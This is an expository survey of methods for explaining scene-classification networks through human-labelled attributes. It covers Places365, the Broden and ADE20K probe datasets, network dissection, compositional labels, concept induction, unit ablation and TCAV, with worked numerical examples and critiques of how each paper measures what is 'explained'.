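# Explaining scene classifiers by labelled attributes and an unexplained remainder

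## Scene classifiers, attribute labels and what "explained" can mean

A scene classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and outputs the kind of place it shows, such as a bedroom, a ski resort or a corn field. It learns to do this from labelled photographs and stores what it learns as millions of unnamed numbers. Since about 2014, researchers have tried to explain these networks' decisions in terms of things a person can point to in the picture. For example, they might attribute a photograph's high bedroom score partly to the bed, partly to the lamp, and partly to a remainder that nobody has a word for.

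Attributes are the named things in a scene. Most are objects (bed, sky, floor) or parts of objects (a chair's leg, a car's wheel), but some are materials, textures or colours. Many papers call them "concepts" instead. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note that definitions of "concept" vary across the literature, and they use it to mean any notion that natural language can describe.

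The share of a classifier's behaviour that attributes account for depends on the classifier and on the images in which people have labelled attributes. It also depends on what each paper counts, more than the papers' shared vocabulary suggests. Most of the central studies appeared between 2014 and 2022, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the same labelled images.

### The 365 classes

The classifier under study is usually trained on Places365, a subset of the Places database. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) describes the full database, which holds more than ten million photographs in 434 categories of place. Places365 contains 365 of those categories, each with more than 4,000 photographs. Its standard version has 1,803,460 training photographs, with between 3,068 and 5,000 per class, plus 50 validation and 900 test photographs per class.

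The list of categories came from an older dataset, SUN, whose makers had searched a lexical database for words for places a person can be in. A place had to have room for a human body, so closets and showers qualified. To find images for each category, Zhou and colleagues combined its name with 696 adjectives (such as messy, sunny and desolate) in search-engine queries, which returned about 60 million candidates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, accepted or rejected candidates, and a classifier trained on the first round of images selected more for them to check. The team also merged near-synonyms, such as ski lodge and ski resort, and had workers re-sort images from pairs of classes that people often confused, such as pond and lake.

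Each photograph in Places365 has one label, which names the whole place. The dataset doesn't record which objects a picture contains, such as a bed, or where they are. The classes also blend into one another, as when a field with more and more trees gradually becomes a forest. Some places, such as ice-skating rinks, have separate indoor and outdoor classes.

The dataset's creators also proposed 16 broader categories. Six are indoors: home and hotel, workplace, shopping and dining, indoor cultural, indoor sports and leisure, and indoor transport. The other ten are water, ice and snow; mountains, desert and sky; forest, field and jungle; outdoor fields and parks; outdoor transport; outdoor man-made; cultural and historical; cabins, gardens and farms; commercial buildings and towns; and industrial and construction. The coarsest grouping has only two categories, indoor and outdoor. These groupings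 are useful because they vary the difficulty of the classification task without changing the network. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) treats the same network as a classifier with 2, 16 and 365 possible answers.

### From photograph to class score

That network is a ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers and the one that recurs most often in this literature. Suppose its input is a photograph of a bedroom, 224 pixels on each side. Layer after layer transforms small patches of the picture, always in the same way at every position, and the last convolutional layer outputs a feature map. This is a grid of 7 by 7 locations with 512 numbers at each. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, treat each location as one sample: a vector $x_p$ of 512 numbers that represents the patch of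 the photograph around position $p$. (The match is loose. By the last layer, information from most of the picture can reach every location.)

A unit is one of the 512 channels. It has one activation value at each of the 49 locations, and these values form its activation map. For example, a unit might be strongly active at the locations over the bed and near zero elsewhere. Activations in this layer are never negative because the layer's last step sets negative values to zero.

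Next the network averages over locations and loses track of where anything was:

$$a = \frac{1}{49}\sum_p x_p$$

The result, $a$, is the feature vector, a single list of 512 numbers for the whole photograph. For each scene class $k$ the last layer holds a class weight vector $w_k$, also 512 numbers long, and a bias $b_k$. The class score is

$$h_k(a) = w_k^\top a + b_k$$

The classifier computes 365 such scores and predicts the class with the highest one. If the "bed" unit averages 0.8 over the photograph and its weight for bedroom is 0.5, it adds 0.4 to the bedroom score. A weight of −0.2 for ski resort would subtract 0.16 from the ski resort score.

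Everything after the feature map is therefore addition and multiplication by fixed weights, which makes it tempting to explain a score as a sum of named contributions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, point out that the order of averaging and weighting does not matter, so $w_k^\top a$ equals the average of $w_k^\top x_p$ over the 49 locations. Each location then has its own contribution to the score, and a researcher can draw the contributions as a heatmap over the photograph. Explaining the score in terms of the feature vector leaves the 17 layers underneath unexamined, so it does not show how the network arrived at that vector.

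An attribute direction is a list of 512 numbers, $v$, with a threshold $t$. The detector for that attribute fires at a location when $v^\top x_p > t$. To learn a direction for beds, researchers collect vectors from patches that show a bed and patches that do not, and fit the linear classifier that best separates them. A single unit is the special case in which $v$ is 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. Lee and colleagues describe single units as the simplest way to represent an attribute and directions as the more general way, better suited to a network that spreads information about beds over many units.

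Attribute directions and class weight vectors belong to the same space, so a researcher can measure how much of the "bedroom" vector lies along the "bed" direction. However, attribute directions need not be orthogonal. If "bed" and "pillow" point in roughly the same direction, the same part of the bedroom vector could be attributed to either.

### Images with attribute labels

Places365 has no attribute labels, so researchers need a second collection of images that does. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls this the probe dataset. Researchers run the trained network on the probe images, without training it further, and relate its activations or predictions to the attributes that people have labelled there. The probe images are typically not the training images, because outlining every bed, lamp and windowpane in 1.8 million photographs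 would take far more work than giving each photograph a one-word label. Ramaswamy and colleagues remark that the choice of probe dataset has come down almost entirely to which datasets have attribute labels.

The main labelled dataset for scenes is ADE20K, which Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) built from about 25,000 images and described in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*. A single expert annotator outlined the contents of each image by hand, with an average of 29 segments per image, and added to the list of names whenever something new turned up. The final list has 3,169 names, with 2,693 for objects or background such as grass and sky and 476 for parts. Parts can have their own parts, such as the rim of a car's wheel. Only the validation images have complete part labels. ADE20K also labels each scene as a whole, with 1,055 scene classes according to *Semantic-Aware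 Scene Recognition* (2019).

Even a careful annotator is not perfectly consistent. The annotator relabelled 61 images after six months, and 82.4% of the pixels received the same label as before. Some of the differences came from sloppier or finer outlines, some from objects missed in one round, and some from naming, such as when the same stretch of ground was labelled "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other. Given this inconsistency, a detector that agreed with the labels everywhere would be suspicious.

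The images come from SUN, Places and LabelMe, another image collection, and the team selected them to cover the 900 scene categories in SUN. ADE20K therefore resembles the training data of a Places365 network, though not in the same proportions. Pascal resembles that data much less. Its 10,103 images grew out of an object-recognition competition, and its scenes centre on 20 object classes. Two later projects added the labels relevant here, Pascal-Context for whole scenes and Pascal-Part for the parts of objects. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues in *Overlooked Factors*.

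The most widely used probe dataset is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled", which *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced. It combines ADE20K, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces (which contributes materials such as wood) and the Describable Textures Dataset (which contributes patterns such as stripes). It has 63,305 images, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022). *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) lists 1,197 attributes: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These counts sum to more than 1,197, presumably because a word like "door" can name both an object and a part. Every attribute has at least ten examples.

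Most Broden labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A program assigned the colour labels. One pixel can have several labels, so a black spot on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Pixel labels let researchers train a detector on the exact location of a bed. If the label only indicates that a bed is somewhere in the image, the detector may learn to respond to the bedside table. Researchers sometimes discard the locations on purpose. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, uses Broden objects but counts an image as a positive example if the object is anywhere in it.

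Broden was pieced together from several sources, and this is visible in its labelled images. *CoProNN* (2024) examined the textures and found "striped" patches from tigers and fish, while the "dotted" and "chequered" ones showed clothes and materials or came from drawing software. A detector for "dotted" might therefore partly detect fabric. *Hide and Seek* (2026) lists plainly wrong labels in a repackaged version of Broden that consists of image crops, but this does not show how many such errors the original contains.

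### Four quantities with one name

With a network and a probe dataset in hand, researchers report what percentage they have explained. They divide by different things.

Zhou and colleagues' network dissection compares every unit with every attribute in Broden. It labels a unit if the regions where the unit is most active overlap well enough with the outlines of some attribute. The share of labelled units describes only the feature map, not the class weight vectors, so a unit that closely matches its label may have almost no influence on any prediction.

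Interpretable Basis Decomposition splits the weight vector for each class into attribute directions and a residual that those directions do not account for. A percentage can then refer to the class weight vector, which is the same for every photograph, or to the score of a single photograph. The percentage of the score varies between photographs because a bedroom with a large bed gets more of its score from "bed".

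The percentage in *ELUDE* measures fidelity, which is how often a surrogate model's answers agree with the network's. Ramaswamy and colleagues train the surrogate, a simple model, to predict the network's answer from the attributes people marked in the image. The surrogate has no access to the network's activations and can match its answers on a quite different basis. Fidelity therefore differs from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation identifies what the network actually uses.

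*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) defines coverage as the percentage of image patches on which at least one detector fires, and describes those patches as "explained". The detectors come from directions that an algorithm found without labels, so a patch can count as explained even if no one has named what is in it.

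The different meanings of "explained" are easy to confuse. A footnote in *ELUDE* compares the share of predictions explained with figures for network dissection and Interpretable Basis Decomposition, but describes both of those figures as shares of the network's neurons.

A made-up network shows how much the numbers can differ. It has two classes, bedroom and ski resort, and four units, which respond to beds, snow, warm light and glare. The probe dataset has labels only for bed and snow, so two of the four units, or 50%, get a label.

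Suppose the attribute directions are the bed unit and the snow unit, and the biases are zero. With the units in the order above, the class weight vector is (3, 0, 4, 0) for bedroom and (0, 3, 0, 4) for ski resort. The "bed" direction accounts for 9 of the bedroom vector's squared length of 25, or 36%. If the bed unit averages 2 in a photograph, the warm-light unit 1 and the others 0, the bedroom score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and the bed unit contributes 6 of that, or 60%.

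The probe dataset has ten photographs, five of bedrooms and five of ski resorts, and the network classifies all of them correctly. In one bedroom photograph, the bed is out of frame. A surrogate with the rule "bedroom if there is a bed, otherwise ski resort" therefore agrees with the network on nine of the ten photographs, or 90%. Each photograph is divided into ten patches. Beds fill two patches in each of the other four bedroom photographs, and snow fills four patches in each of the five ski resort photographs. The bed and snow detectors detect exactly these patches, so coverage is 28 of the 100 patches.

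The surrogate agrees with the network on all ten photographs if its rule becomes "ski resort if there is snow, otherwise bedroom". The network is unchanged, and neither the old rule nor the new one includes the warm light that supplied 40% of that bedroom's score.

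## Matching single units to labelled attributes

The simplest way to explain a scene classifier with attributes is to label its units one at a time. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) started this line of work with *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, in which they found units that respond to particular objects in a network trained only to classify places. The network was an AlexNet, an older design with fewer layers than ResNet18, and had 256 units in its last convolutional layer. They trained it on 2.4 million photographs from 205 classes of the Places database, and it picked the right class 50.0% of the time.

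### The two experiments of 2014

In the first experiment, the team simplified photographs that the network classified correctly. They repeatedly removed the segment whose loss lowered the correct class score least, until the network misclassified the photograph. What remained was roughly the least the network needed to recognize the scene. In one version, software cut the photograph into segments. In the other, the segments were objects that people had outlined in the SUN database, so the team could count which objects remained. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, the wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstores and paintings in 81% of art galleries.

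These percentages can understate how often the network uses an object. If a bed or a lamp alone would be enough for "bedroom", only one of them has to remain in the image, so the network may well use walls in many of the bedrooms where the wall disappeared. The experiment also doesn't show whether any single unit detects beds.

In the second experiment, the team collected the 60 images that activated each unit most and showed people only the region of each image responsible for the activation. They had found the size of that region by covering small patches of an image, at about 5,000 positions, and recording how much the activation changed. In the last layer the region averaged 72 pixels across, although the architecture allows for 195.

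Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk named the theme of each unit's 60 images in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple colours to whole scenes. The team kept the units for which more than 75% of the images fitted the theme, about 60% of the units in each layer.

Most units in early layers responded to colours and simple patterns, and later layers had more units that responded to objects. In the last layer, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. But 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects. The paper suggests that the network may not have finished learning, or may also represent scenes through textures and parts.

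They also asked why units detect some objects and not others. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in SUN, and at 0.84 with the number of scene classes for which it is the most informative object. Objects that help to tell places apart therefore tend to get more units. This would be expected if the classifier relies on those objects, but a correlation across objects can't show that it does.

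### Network dissection

Asking people to study 60 images per unit is slow for networks with thousands of units. *Network Dissection* replaced the workers with the attribute outlines in Broden. The procedure starts by running the network on every probe image and setting a threshold $T_k$ for each unit $k$, such that the unit exceeds it at only 0.5% of all locations. The next step is to enlarge the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the labelled image, blending between neighbouring values, and to keep the pixels above the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the outline of attribute $c$ in the same image, the score is the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the dataset:

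$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The unit gets the name of its best-scoring attribute if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose the probe dataset has 1,000 photographs of 10,000 pixels each, or 10 million pixels in all. A unit's mask then covers about 50,000 pixels. Beds cover 80,000 pixels, and 20,000 of these lie inside the mask. The union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 20,000 = 110,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.18 and the unit counts as a bed detector. Lamps cover 10,000 pixels and share 2,000 with the mask. Their IoU is 2,000 / 58,000, or 0.034, which is just too low for the unit to count as a lamp detector.

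The cut-off is lenient. With the same areas, a unit could be labelled "bed" with an overlap of just over 5,000 pixels, even though nearly nine-tenths of its mask lies on other things. The cut-off can also rule out large attributes. If walls cover 2 million pixels, a unit whose entire mask lies on walls scores only 50,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.025 and gets no label.

In the longer version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues explain that they chose the tight activation threshold to bring out specific objects. A looser threshold shifts the best labels towards colours, textures and large regions. In their examples, a unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses are both labelled as "brown" detectors when the threshold is loose. They also report that changing the 0.04 cut-off affects how many units get labels but not how networks rank against each other.

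Human raters also checked the labels, on an AlexNet trained on the 205 scene classes. They first judged descriptions that other people had written, and accepted them for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. Of these, 114 were object units, 23 texture, 21 scene, 16 part, 12 colour and 8 material. The 2014 procedure had left 141 object units in a network of the same design, so human counts depend on the protocol too. For the 194 units, raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, against 91% of the human-written ones. For automatic labels, the share was 86% on scene units but only 39% on texture units.

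Networks are compared by the number of different attributes that have at least one matching unit. ResNet matched the most attributes, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained on scenes matched more than those trained on objects. A wide layer has more chances to match an attribute, which Zhou and colleagues list among the method's biases. Tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units increased the number of attributes matched, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

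With 1,197 attributes to choose from, one might suspect that almost anything would match one of them. *Network Dissection* tests this by mixing the units. If $f(x)$ is the list of 256 activations at a location, multiplying it by a random rotation matrix $Q$ gives 256 new "units", each a blend of all the old ones. No information is lost, because the rest of the network, $g$, can undo the rotation first:

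$$g(Q^\top Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

After a full rotation, the number of distinct matched attributes fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. So the original units line up with human words far better than random directions do, and the size of the vocabulary can't explain the difference.

The rotation also left every prediction unchanged. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers for Places365, the network reached 51.7% accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9% on unrotated ones. A network can lose four-fifths of its matched attributes and still classify scenes about as well, so I wouldn't use the number of labelled units to measure how much of a classifier's behaviour the attributes explain.

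### Labels that combine attributes

Even the best single attribute often fits a unit poorly. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) dissected the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, and the IoU of each unit's best single attribute averaged 0.059. They then allowed labels that join attributes with AND, OR and NOT. The outline for "bed OR sofa", for example, contains every pixel that belongs to either.

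There are too many combinations to try them all. The search extends each of the ten best labels so far with one more attribute, keeps the ten best results and repeats. With up to ten attributes per label, the mean IoU rose to 0.099. Unit 106 had the single label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its longer label lists pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. The unit responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single word.

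Longer labels also distinguish similar units better. With one-attribute labels, 10 units shared "bed" and 15 shared "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belonged to a single unit. With three-attribute labels, 97% did, though four units still shared "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)".

Some of the gain in IoU arises simply because a longer formula can fit the mask more closely. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 randomly chosen units by eye. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. A label's words aren't enough to tell these two groups apart. The images for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" share vertical rails, for which Broden has no label, even though the words seem unrelated.

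*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces hand-drawn outlines with those from a segmentation model. The user supplies a list of words, the model marks where each one appears in the probe images, and the search for combinations uses those marks. For the 512 units of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, the labels for the strongest activations had a mean IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 using hand-drawn outlines. Raters judged both kinds of labels equally well aligned with the images.

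However, the two methods agreed on only 56% of the attributes in those labels. Some disagreements are trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player". Others are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often marked upright tanks as arcade machines. If different words can score about equally well, a high IoU is weak evidence for any particular word.

The main advantage is that missing words are easy to add. Unit 1 seemed to respond to shop windows, which ADE20K has no label for, and both methods had assigned it labels such as "trade name". La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing terms to the list, and the new label scored higher. A wrong suggestion does no harm, because the search drops any word that doesn't improve the match.

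### Concept induction

Concept induction requires only a list of the objects in each photograph, whereas dissection also requires their locations. It uses logic to find a description that separates the photographs that activate a unit from those that do not. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) tried it on a small scene classifier. They fine-tuned a ResNet50V2 on ADE20K photographs from ten scene classes, including bathroom, bedroom, highway and skyscraper, and reached a validation accuracy of 86%. They studied a layer of 64 units near the output, each of which has one value for the whole photograph and no activation map.

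The team ran 1,370 ADE20K photographs through the network. For each unit, the positive examples were photographs that produced at least 80% of the unit's highest activation, and the negative examples were those that produced 20% or less. Unit 1 peaked at 10.90, so its cut-offs were 8.72 and 2.18. A program linked ADE20K's object names to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, then looked for a description that was true of the positives and false of the negatives. The score, called coverage, is the share of these examples that the description sorts correctly. For unit 1, the highest-scoring description was "cross walk", with a coverage of 0.994.

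A poor description can have high coverage when most examples are negative. If a unit has 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a description that fits no photograph has a coverage of 0.99. "Dishcloth and toaster" had a coverage of 0.999 for unit 6, yet only 16% of new images of dishcloths and toasters activated the unit.

Those new images came from a second stage, which provides the evidence for the labels. The team searched Google Images for each label, collected up to 200 results and confirmed the label if at least 80% of them activated the unit. This confirmed the labels of 20 of the 64 units. On images held back for a statistical test, 19 of the 20 units responded significantly more strongly to their own label than to the other labels. The exception was the "building" unit, which was active on 81% of building images and 73% of the others.

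The paper defines "activated" as reaching 80% of the unit's maximum, but its reported averages rule this out. If 91% of the held-back crosswalk images had reached that threshold, 8.72, their mean activation would be at least 7.9, but the paper reports 4.17. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) gives matching percentages for any activation above zero, which is surely the right reading. Under this reading, it is much easier for a label to pass the test that 80% of its images activate the unit.

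The 2024 paper addresses the problem that units also respond to images without the attribute. Unit 43, labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway), was active on 96% of images of central reservations and on 85% of other images. Its response rate on the other images falls to 19.7% at a threshold of 40% of the unit's maximum, and to 2.9% at 60%. Combining units also reduces these false responses. One "skyscraper" unit was active on 55% of images without skyscrapers, but four related units were all active together on only 13%. However, the four were active together on 81% of skyscraper images, compared with 99% for the single unit.

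Dalal and colleagues define a label's error margin as the rate at which the unit is active on images without the attribute. They mistakenly read it as the chance that a detection is wrong, which also depends on how common the attribute is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show a crosswalk. Unit 1 was active on 89% of crosswalk images and 29% of others, so it would be active on about 44 of the 50 and about 275 of the other 950. About 86% of its detections would be wrong, although the error margin is 29%, and that share would be higher still for a rarer attribute.

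The margins also depend on which images are used. The team checked them on 1,050 ADE20K photographs, after paying workers to add missing labels. For central reservations, the share of other images that activated the unit at all fell from 85% to 45%. For crosswalks, the share at the 40% threshold rose from 1.5% to 9.8%.

How concept induction ranks against other ways of proposing labels depends on whether one counts labels or units. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) compared it with CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to choose among 20,000 common English words, and with GPT-4, which they gave the object lists. By their count, concept induction produced 19 different labels that passed both the web-image and the statistical test, GPT-4 produced 12 and CLIP-Dissect five. Counted by units, GPT-4 led with 25, followed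 by concept induction with 19 and CLIP-Dissect with eight.

The most recent test is *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, which Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler presented at a conference in December 2025. They repeated the procedure with another network, InceptionV3, and the ten largest classes of SUN2012. Of 64 labels, 32 passed the web-image test, and 29 of those also passed the statistical one. The method carries over to a second dataset and architecture but has the same weakness there, since confirmed units were active on between 23% and 78% of images retrieved for other labels.

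Some of the confirmed labels explain little. Six units were labelled "snowy mountain", which is one of the ten classes the network had to predict, so the label only restates the class. Another unit was labelled "broccoli and cheese" and was active on 94% of the web images for those words. A classifier of bathrooms, streets and mountains seems unlikely to have a unit for broccoli. Perhaps the unit responds to something that food photographs share with kitchens or dining rooms, but the web test can't show whether it does.

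### From a label to a role in the prediction

A correct label does not show whether a unit matters to the classification, because dissection ignores the class weight vectors. To explain individual predictions with their labels, Zhou and colleagues ranked units by weight times activation and displayed only the top ones. In one example, a classifier of human activities, built on features from a scene network, mistook gardening for cutting vegetables. One of the top-ranked units had responded to the ground as if it were a table. But a unit's large contribution to the score does not show what the network would have predicted without it. Researchers have to switch units off to find that out.

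The label also describes only a small part of what a unit does. A ResNet18 feature map has 49 locations, and a unit's mask contains 0.5% of them on average, or about one location in every four photographs. The class score uses the average over all 49 locations in every photograph, so most of the activation that enters the score was not used to choose the label.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for a label of up to three attributes in each range. In the weakest range, 93% of units got labels like "black OR blue OR grey". The search returns the same kind of label for untrained networks, so these labels are uninformative. Stronger activations had more specific labels. Unit 455, for instance, responds to streets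 in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Unit 368's labels include windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third.

Over the whole range, about 85% of the 128 inspected units responded to unrelated things, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found among the strongest activations alone. A unit with five labels has more chances to look inconsistent than a unit with one, and the judgements were subjective, so I would treat the 85% as a rough estimate. The measurement at the strongest activations, where labels should work best, is firmer. On average, only 14% of the pixels in a unit's mask lay on its best single attribute, or 15% with three attributes per label.

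Labels can still predict a network's behaviour, including its failures. Mu and Andreas found that one of the units with the largest weights for "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other architectures trained on the same scenes did not make this mistake, so it was specific to that network. The network also tended to be more accurate on images that activated well-explained units, but the correlation was modest (0.31).

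Mu and Andreas warn against treating a label as causal proof that the network encodes an attribute. They also warn against concluding that a network doesn't represent beds because it has no "bed" unit, since many units together can represent them.

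## Changing the network or the image and watching the prediction

Suppose a unit in a scene classifier responds to chairlifts, but all the weights leading out of it are zero. Its activation would correlate almost perfectly with ski resorts, but removing it wouldn't change the network's predictions. To find out whether a network uses something, researchers change only that and compare the predictions before and after. They can change the network, by switching off units or shifting activations along an attribute direction, or the photograph, by removing an object.

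### Switching off units

In an early test of this kind, Morcos and colleagues found that units tuned to one class were no more important to overall accuracy than other units, and suggested that studying them might mislead. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but measured accuracy for each class separately. They silenced a single unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 classes of place by setting its weights and bias to zero, then tested the network on validation images.

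One unit in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Switching off a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Switching off any single unit in this layer reduced overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the units, it reduced accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points.

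The largest of 365 changes will be large partly by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed a random direction instead of a unit by rotating the activations at random, as in network dissection, setting one rotated coordinate to zero and rotating everything back. The worst-hit class lost less than when they removed a unit. Chance inflates the maximum in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

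The team also tested whether a unit's overlap with the labelled Broden attributes predicts which class removing the unit would harm most. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets to make this prediction. On the units of two other AlexNets, it was right 38.7% of the time, far better than chance with 365 classes.

Removing several units lowers accuracy much more than removing one. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit lowered that class's accuracy most. The average loss was about 28 percentage points after five units and over 40 after ten. Average accuracy started at about 50%, so removing ten of the layer's 256 units eliminated most of it. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

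Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a similar test on VGG-16, a deeper network with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they measured how accurately the network told that class from all others, such as ski resorts from all other places, balancing the two groups so that guessing gives 50%. They ranked units by how much accuracy fell when each was removed alone. They used training images for the ranking and validation images for the final measurements, so that units that looked important by luck would not inflate the result.

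| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | Choosing among 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resort | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The drop from 81.4% understates how many more ski resorts the network misses when units are removed. If the network almost never mistakes another place for a ski resort, 81.4% means that it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts, since the average of 63% and 100% is about 81.4%. By the same arithmetic, it recognizes 28% of them without the four units and 7% without the twenty.

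Bau and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the ski resort experiment for all 365 classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced its yes-or-no accuracy to 53.0% on average. Keeping those 20 and removing the other 492 reduced accuracy by only 3.6 points.

The second of these results is easy to overinterpret. A network with 20 units left is almost useless for naming places in general, as the 2.1% shows. The yes-or-no problem mixes ski resorts with every other kind of place, few of which have snow, so 20 units may well be enough to tell a ski resort from a kitchen or a street but not from a snowfield.

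The experiments do not measure how much labelled attributes explain, because Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units for their effect, regardless of their labels, and switching off a "snow" unit also removes its response to anything else that activates it. They did find that units important to many classes match attributes better than units important to only one class, such as ski resorts, or to none.

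Attacks on the network provide separate evidence that these units matter. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to notice, but the network then classified it as a bedroom. The alteration weakened the responses of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and strengthened those of units for beds, heads and sofas, though the photograph showed none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose responses changed most were those the removal tests had ranked as important to the original class or the false one.

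Training affects how heavily a network relies on a few units to recognize a class. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout, randomly switching off half the units in its last convolutional layer in each training batch. Its accuracy was only two points lower, but removing any single unit reduced accuracy on any class far less, and fewer units matched an attribute. A network like this can still rely on beds even if removing any single unit doesn't reveal it.

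### Moving along an attribute direction

If many units together represent beds, it makes more sense to change them together. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method for this, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They take the activations $f_l(x)$ of each photograph $x$ at some layer $l$ and learn an attribute direction $v_C$, scaled to length 1, that separates photographs showing attribute $C$ from random photographs.

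Let $h_{l,k}$ be the score of class $k$ as a function of the activations at layer $l$. The sensitivity of that score to attribute $C$ is the rate at which it changes as the activations move a tiny distance along $v_C$:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of photographs of the class for which the change is positive. If there are $n$ photographs of class $k$ and the sensitivity is above zero for $n_+$ of them, then

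$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{n_+}{n}$$

If a small step towards "bed" raises the bedroom score in 90 of 100 bedroom photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. A large increase in the bedroom score counts the same as a tiny one.

In the last layer of a ResNet18, the score for class $k$ is $w_k^\top a + b_k$. Its gradient is the class weight vector $w_k$ for every photograph, so the sensitivity is always $w_k^\top v_C$. The TCAV score is therefore 1 if that number is positive and 0 if it is negative, however close to zero it is. Even a random direction gets one of these two extreme scores. In earlier layers the gradient differs between photographs, so intermediate scores are possible.

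Random images also produce a direction with a score. Kim and colleagues therefore train each attribute's direction many times, typically 500, against different batches of random photographs, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Later users often compare the attribute's scores with those of random directions instead. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), for instance, trains 30 directions per attribute and obtains the random directions by separating one set of random images from another. The average score of the random directions is usually close to 0.5.

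To check TCAV against a known result, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested each network on photographs without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would do badly. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks, and the TCAV score was higher for the image than for the caption. For cucumbers, both accuracy and the TCAV score for the image rose with the share of wrong captions in training.

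Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found that TCAV's statistical test lets through nearly anything. Their alternative, RCAV (Robust Concept Activation Vectors), takes a step of definite length $\alpha$ and records the change in the predicted probability $p_{l,k}$ of the class:

$$s_{C,k}(x) = p_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \alpha v_C) - p_{l,k}(f_l(x))$$

A longer step can reveal effects that the slope at the starting point misses, for example when the probability rises at first and then levels off. The score for a class is the share of its photographs for which $s_{C,k}(x)$ is not negative, minus 0.5, so zero means no consistent effect.

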